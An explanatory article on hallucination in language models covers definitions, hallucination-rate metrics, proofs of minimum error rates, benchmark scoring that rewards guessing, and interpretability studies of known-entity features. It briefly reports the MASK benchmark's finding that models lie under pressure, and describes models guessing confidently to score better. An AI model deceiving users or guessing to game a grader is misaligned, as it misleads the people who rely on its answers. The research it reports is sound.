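# Reducing hallucination in AI systems through explainability and robustness research

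## Hallucination, explainability and robustness: the basic terms

A hallucination is a false statement, or one unsupported by its sources, that a model presents as fact. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce fluent hallucinations when they answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The term came from machine translation, where, according to *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), researchers applied it to output that read well in the target language but had lost its connection with the source sentence. Some critics object that the word suggests a mind with faulty perceptions, but it is still widely used.

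Two research programmes try to make hallucinations rarer or less harmful. Explainability research tries to help people understand why a model produced a given output. Robustness research tries to keep a system reliable when users reword their questions or when inputs are misleading, adversarial or unlike its training data. How much either will achieve in the near term is disputed, partly because people use the basic terms loosely. Two people who define hallucination differently can correctly report rates for the same model on the same test that differ by a factor of two.

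### What counts as a hallucination

Not every wrong answer is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that has to press "Submit" on a web payment form. The form has a "Confirm Payment" button and a cancel button, but no "Submit" button. If the program says it will now click "Submit", it has hallucinated, because the page contradicts its claim. If it had described the page correctly and then pressed the wrong button, they would call that a planning error. Ignorance is also different from hallucination. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that never learned a fact could output nothing, or something generic. The model hallucinates when it makes a claim about the missing fact instead.

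Liu and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. An evaluation has to specify a reference world W (whatever counts as true for the task), a view V (the part of W that the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function T then marks each claim as true, false or unknown. For an input x and an output y that contains the set of claims C(y):

y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false.

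Under this rule, a claim marked "unknown" does not count as a hallucination. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country, then states that its population is two million. They mark that claim unknown, so by itself it is not a hallucination. It does count under the wider definition, false *or unsupported*. It also counts under the criteria used for RAGTruth, a set of model responses based on supplied passages, in which human annotators mark every span that conflicts with the passage or lacks support in it.

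A lie differs from a hallucination in the belief and intent behind it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief B, with the intent that the receiver take S as true. To avoid the question of whether a program has beliefs, the paper treats as a belief the answer that a model gives consistently when no prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. It then tests whether the answer changes under pressure. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, accuracy rose with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). More knowledge should therefore prevent some hallucinations, but it does not protect against lies, and a test that grades only the final answer cannot distinguish the two.

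Outdated facts are the hardest case to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. The model names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, although the Paris Games have since taken place. *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination, since the answer agrees with everything the model had access to. Other classifications, including one that Brunello reviews, list outdated information among the causes of hallucination. Separating outdated facts from invented ones is useful in practice because correcting the former requires a newer source, while preventing the latter requires a model that doesn't invent facts.

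The Olympics example involves the distinction between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a text the model was given. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case where the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers "1998" is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats "2001" is faithful but wrong. Which answer is the failure depends on the task. Someone summarising a contract wants to know what it says, mistakes included, but someone looking up a date wants the correct one.

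Many authors also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but their definitions differ. In the older usage, which Brunello sets out, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text and an extrinsic one is a claim that the text can neither confirm nor refute. If the text lists green, yellow and red as the colours of apples, "apples could only be blue" is intrinsic and "all apples are delicious" is extrinsic. Bang and colleagues use intrinsic to mean inconsistent with the input, which includes claims the input does not support, and extrinsic to mean inconsistent with the training data. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) follow them in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, and under this definition the claim about delicious apples becomes intrinsic. *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, an article from the German research institute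 Fraunhofer IKS, nearly reverses the terms. It calls misreporting of supplied information extrinsic and errors from the model's own internal content intrinsic, so the claim about blue apples becomes extrinsic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites another usage, in which the terms name causes (the model or its knowledge) rather than kinds of output. A result about "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without checking which definition it uses, and the longer phrases "unfaithful to the supplied text" and "false about the world" are safer.

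### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to an input x is the product of the steps:

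p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

At each step, every token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each list and transforms the result. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. The final layer gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling.

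Suppose someone asks when a small-town bridge opened, and the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.40, 1932 a probability of 0.35, and spreads the rest over other years. (The numbers are invented, and for simplicity each year is one token.) Sampling will produce "1932" about one time in three. The reader then sees "The bridge opened in 1932", worded as confidently as a statement of the capital of France, but doesn't see the 0.35. The model generates the rest of its answer from text that now includes 1932, so later sentences tend to fit the error. Brunello calls this snowballing.

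The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a large body of text. For smaller open models, Brunello puts the amount at about 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia is about 6 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the lower figure, and most of the rest comes from the web, where nobody can check it piece by piece. In post-training, developers adjust the model further with example conversations and with rewards for responses that people or automatic graders prefer. This stage strongly influences whether the model answers a doubtful question or declines it. Neither stage adds a step that looks up a statement before the model makes it. A system can search documents or the web only if its builders connect it to them.

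### What explainability and robustness could change

Interpretability is the part of explainability that studies a model's internal computation. It requires access to the model's activations, or at least its token probabilities, and outsiders often lack this access for commercial models. Three terms recur in the literature. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Steering means changing activations while the model runs to change its output.

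In the bridge example, the model's uncertainty appeared in the numbers but not in the sentence. If a probe can detect such uncertainty, the system can reduce hallucinations by withholding the answer, searching for a source or steering towards declining, and developers can use the same reading as a reward in training. Whether the uncertainty can be detected has to be tested. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty on four tasks and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

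Other explainability work focuses on the user rather than the model's internals. Its main method is grounding, which means supporting a statement with a source that the model was given or has cited. A citation gives readers a way to catch a false statement before acting on it, but does not by itself make false statements less likely. It therefore mainly reduces the severity of a hallucination, which is how much harm it does, given how hard it is to notice and what people do because they believe it.

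Robustness can reduce how often a model hallucinates in two ways. It can stop the model from switching from a right answer to a wrong one because the question was worded differently, contained a false premise or came with a misleading document. It can also lead the model to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Abstention lowers coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, so avoiding falsehoods may also mean losing some correct answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a program that says it is unsure how to proceed with the payment form has avoided a hallucination but has not completed the payment.

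Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty of them are correct. A system can use the confidence figure to decide when to abstain, and a reader can use it to decide which answers to check. All of these methods, including probes, face distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. A probe that separates true from false statements about geography may do much worse on medical notes.

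### What a hallucination rate divides by

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that are hallucinated, and it depends on which outputs are counted. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 test questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines 30. It is wrong on 20% of all questions, 29% of the 70 it attempted, and 40% of the 50 it did not answer correctly.

The 40% figure is the one that AA-Omniscience reports. This is a widely quoted benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and it asks short, difficult factual questions without giving the model any documents or search tools. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how a second model then grades each answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct,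 "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the rate as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

It is accompanied by an index that runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues compute the index as 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, which gives 30 for the invented model. Artificial Analysis now calls it the Net Score on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, but the principle is the same. Correct answers earn points, hallucinated answers lose points, and abstentions have no effect. Version 1.1 cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 and dropped those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from the first version.

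The measures part company as soon as a model changes. The first row below is the case already worked; the others alter it.

| Right / wrong / declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 30 |
| 50 / 10 / 40 | 10% | 17% | 20% | 40 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 20% | 22% | 67% | 50 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

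In the third row, the model answers twenty more questions correctly and gives the same number of wrong answers as before, yet its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rises from 40% to 67%. This happens because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions a user might ask. Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for one setting of GPT-5, which implies wrong answers to about 49% of the questions, on a set chosen for its difficulty. The index also has a weakness, shown in the last row. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in that first round. Outdated facts distort the benchmark little, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first became available in 2025.

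The hallucination rate for long answers also depends on the unit being counted. If 100 reports contain 20 claims each, and 30 of the reports contain a single false claim, then 30% of the reports contain a hallucination but only 1.5% of the claims are hallucinated. In their analysis of RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues count by response, so a response with one bad span counts as hallucinated. Other tests split the text and grade each claim. Liu and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has actually reduced, which is impossible to answer without knowing the unit and the denominator.

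### Severity

None of these rates measures how much harm an error does. A rough way to account for harm is to multiply how often errors occur by the share of them that readers miss and by how much damage a missed error does.

If a system makes 10 crude errors in 100 answers, such as putting Yuri Gagarin on the Moon, and readers catch 95% of them, an average of 0.5 errors per 100 answers go unnoticed. If another system makes only 2 errors in 100 answers, but they are plausible ones, such as a wrong dosage or a court case with a believable name, readers might catch only 25% of them, leaving 1.5 unnoticed. The second system makes a fifth as many errors, but three times as many get past readers, and people are more likely to act on them. Largely for this reason, Fraunhofer IKS considers wrong answers delivered with high confidence particularly dangerous in critical settings.

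In one real case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims for flights already booked and taken, but the answer did not look odd, and he relied on it. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages.

Readers can miss a larger share of errors as the error rate falls. If a system improves from 10 errors per hundred answers to 5, but its readers trust it more and catch only 60% of errors instead of 80%, they still miss two errors per hundred answers.

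## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

Pre-training tends to produce plausible errors, which readers tend to miss. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model trained to predict text well will generate certain kinds of falsehood at or above a minimum rate, even if every statement in its training data is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and may decline, and also tried to explain why post-training leaves so many hallucinations in place. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

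### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala start from what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One of their examples is that someone named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, they find no statistical reason for a model to get number comparisons wrong, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, because it can learn the rule for them.

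The proof depends on how often new text mentions an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training data. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, devised by Alan Turing, for estimating this kind of frequency. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. An item that appeared once could easily not have appeared at all, so the number of such items indicates how much the sample missed.

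Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. It mentions 20 million people once each and another 10 million people eight times each. (The numbers are invented.) People mentioned only once account for 20% of the statements, so about one in five further statements from the same source would be about someone the training set doesn't mention. A model that closely imitates the source will also write about such people roughly a fifth of the time. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because the training data doesn't show which of the 365 possible dates is right.

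Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Strictly, the 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the invented training set, two-thirds of the people appear only once.

Kalai and Vempala's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

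hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, n is the number of training documents, F is the number of true facts of the relevant type, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods of that type. A model is calibrated here if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in real text. This is different from whether the confidence it states is calibrated. The proof also assumes an unchanging world, at most one arbitrary fact per document, and no prompt.

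The term 300 × F/H is negligible for sandwiches, since the false combinations of eater, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues' later theorem repairs this and allows for prompts and abstentions:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is the miscalibration. For the invented training set this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model that would err at most 20.1% of the time on the same data, so the bound is close to the best possible. The proof in the paper's supplement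 uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training.

More training data may not reduce hallucination much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the sample is, and that developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data.

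The single-occurrence argument does not explain some hallucinations, however. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear many times, in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in library indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. They also see no statistical reason for a system to be unfaithful to a supplied text, since it could check its output against the text. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) largely support the argument where it does apply.

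*Innovation* (2026) points out another limit of the original framework, which defines truth only by the source of the training data. If that source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

### From judging statements to generating them

The single-occurrence result is a special case of a more general theorem, which compares generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. A model that writes only valid text has in effect classified every candidate as valid or invalid, so a model whose probabilities poorly separate the two should also write errors.

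To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x in the training source, which they assume contains no errors, and let q(x) be the probability that the trained model gives it. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q puts on E. The judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, takes half its items from the training source and half at random from E. An item passes as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. If err_iiv is the share of items that this rule misjudges, then

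err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid texts. δ is the gap between the total probability that q gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that p gives to them.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging an item. The first is to pass an error as valid. Such an error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is to reject a valid text because it falls below the threshold. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the source does. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest has to go to errors.

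Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half the test, and δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

The bound is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ were large, the model could predict its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and pre-training tends to remove such easy improvements. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, however, that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure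 quite what the theorem requires.

A model can therefore avoid errors by giving up this kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would imitate web text poorly, but it would never hallucinate. For this reason, they argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pre-training.

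### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, but it often fails to. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues blame confident falsehoods on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a chance c of being right, it earns c points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever it has some chance of success. Even a randomly chosen day of the year has one chance in 365 of being correct. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.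 The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, the average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2; the *Nature* version gives 3.) Declining always scores zero, so a model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. The table shows the average score for answering at several confidence levels.

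| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model that gave a probability of 0.40 to the bridge having opened in 1931 should therefore answer "1931" under ordinary grading and decline to answer under any of these penalties. The AA-Omniscience index corresponds to a penalty of 1.

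OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from the other three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
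| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking. This is good evidence that accuracy scores can hide hallucination, but weaker evidence that they cause it, because the two models differ in many ways besides their readiness to guess. OpenAI also released the newer model despite its lower accuracy, so accuracy scores evidently don't determine every release decision.

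Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this method cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. It also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question offered half credit for declining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the method improved all four models' scores.

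Even without the two-answer method, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 on a scale where a wrong answer loses one point. But it did not make the models decline often enough when the penalties were larger. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

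The experiment changed the prompts but not the training, so it can show which methods a scoreboard would favour, but not how much hallucination past scoreboards have caused. Training methods that reward abstention test the incentive explanation more directly.

### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) conclude in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They reason about a simplified formal world in which a function f assigns exactly one correct output to every input s. A language model is a computable function h, meaning a program can compute its output for any input in finite time, and h[i] is the model after i training examples. The model hallucinates if, for every i, there is some input s where h[i](s) ≠ f(s).

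The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. It arranges answers in a grid, with a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every question. It then defines the truth by changing each answer on the diagonal, as in this small example.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
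| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

If models are numbered in an endless list, the correct answer to each question can be defined to differ from the answer of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. If the correct answer instead differs from the answers of all models up to that number, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The stages of a single model's training also form a list, so for any computable model there is some function f of correct answers that it gets wrong.

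The proof is valid, but it relies on a function f constructed to contradict the models. It shows that every model errs in some possible world, but not that every model errs in the actual one, where facts such as people's birthdays were not chosen to contradict a model. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because the formal world is part of the real world. Their most concrete support is a set of computational problems too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of n characters over a two-letter alphabet. At n = 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings, so no model could finish. But a model can reply that the list is too long to print without stating anything false.

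That reply would still count as a hallucination under their formal definition, because it is not the output f(s). By the same definition, the program with a database and a calculator hallucinates whenever it says it doesn't know. Xu and colleagues drop this implication in their discussion and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They correctly add that once a model answers a question outside its training data, one can construct a world in which the answer is wrong. That answer may still be right in the actual world.

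The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will hallucinate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that hallucination is inevitable in this sense but deny that this explains the problems people have with language models in practice. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate, because people don't draw their questions evenly from an infinite list. Any probability distribution over questions puts nearly all its weight on a finite number of them, and a lookup table can answer a finite number of questions without error if the answers are known.

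Finally, the proof assumes that a model learns about f only from input-output examples. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge. But a search tool helps only if it finds information that settles the question. A model combined with a fixed database is still a computable function, so one could construct a world in which it fails.

Some later work also concludes that hallucination is inevitable. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers from the theorem that developers should reduce and manage hallucinations rather than try to eliminate them, and that outside sources and human oversight are indispensable. The theorem is weak support for this advice, though the advice may be sensible. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues for inevitability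 from a different premise, that models operate in an open world. OpenAI replies to claims of inevitability that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

A model must recognise when it is uncertain to abstain at the right times. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can reliably adjust their answers to a stated confidence threshold. They also cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones.

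### Missing knowledge and the incentive to guess

Better knowledge would prevent many hallucinations. A developer can add facts missing from the training data, correct common misconceptions in it, or connect the model to a search tool. OpenAI reports that some models reach nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, so they can hallucinate on very few of that test's questions.

Models also make errors when they already have the information they need. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, when the correct number is one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, got the right number by spelling the word out, without needing any new information. Invented references may have a similar cause, since Kalai and colleagues note that a neural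 network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does.

Neither remedy helps when no answer is available. Some birthdays are unlisted and some questions are too ambiguous to answer, so even a model with perfect search will sometimes have to guess or decline. If its training rewarded guessing, it will tend to guess whenever a search fails. Recognising a gap in knowledge can require less ability than filling it. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply decline a question in the language, while a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

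The SimpleQA comparison illustrates how much this choice matters. The two models answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, 24% and 22%, but one was wrong on 75% and the other on 26%. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain that gap. A model that answered every question would have to get 74% right to match the lower error rate, more than three times the share either model got right.

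## What interpretability finds inside a model that hallucinates

In a few language models, interpretability researchers have found part of the mechanism that influences whether the model answers a question or declines. By manipulating it, they made one model decline to say where LeBron James was born, and made it invent a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. Using the same techniques to make models reliably more truthful has been harder.

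### How researchers find and test a mechanism

Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms the result. Both add their output to the token's list of numbers, a running total called the residual stream:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output.

Each component of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can split the final prediction into the contributions of individual components (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The feed-forward blocks consist of neurons, each of which adds something to the stream when a certain pattern appears there.

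It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept, but most respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders of this form:

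a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc), and x ≈ a·W_dec + b_dec.

Here x is the list of activations and a is a much longer list of feature strengths. The autoencoder learns the values of W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each nonzero feature, so the autoencoder has to describe each x with few features. For example, it might describe the activations for the token "Jordan" as 6 × "basketball" + 4 × "familiar name" (invented numbers), with all other features at zero. People label each feature after reading texts that activate it, so a label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

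An autoencoder can show that a feature is active without showing how the network computed it. The forum post *Localising recognition* notes this limit for features that respond to familiar names. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace that computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They first trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but has 30 million features in place of its feed-forward neurons. For a given prompt, they then computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

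In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". Since this graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

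An intervention of this kind is much better evidence than a correlation, because a feature could be active whenever a model hallucinates without affecting the answer. If changing the feature changes the answer in the predicted way, the feature has some causal influence, although other parts of the network may matter more.

### The known-entity mechanism

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that register whether a model has facts about a name. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, to complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Each feature then received a score, measured on the last token of the name:

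separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature that is active on 80% of the unknown names and 5% of the known ones would score 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05). Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that detect known names. The researchers compared each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and picked the feature with the highest, which ruled out features that worked only for, say, basketball players.

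In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature responds to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature responds to *20 Angry Men*, "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often, as expected if the features track what a model has learned.

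To test for causation, the researchers steered the chat version of the model. Steering adds a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the residual stream:

new x = x + α·d.

Adding the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on questions about unknown names and made the model decline the question about LeBron James. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to describe Wilson Brown, a made-up player, as a baseball professional born on 1 August 1994. The added vectors were around twice the size of the whole residual stream, so these results don't show how much the features matter in normal operation. A gentler test supports the causal claim. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction.

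Part of the effect occurs through attention. Certain heads in the later layers retrieve facts about the name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduces that attention even for known names, so the feature seems to hinder recall as well as favour a refusal. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

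Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of it using an attribution graph. When they gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they put the question in the chat format, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default.
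2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Words about sport activate features that favour naming a sport, but for Batkin the "can't answer" group outweighs them.
4. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave one-word answers such as "Underspecified". Contrary to prediction, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they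 had captured only part of the mechanism.

On this account, the model declines by default and hallucinates when something wrongly switches that default off. The default comes from post-training, since the bare text produced "Pickleball". The ability to recognize names appears to predate post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found features using autoencoders trained on Gemma's base model, and those features controlled refusals in the chat model.

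### A half-familiar name

The mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said that it couldn't confidently name one.

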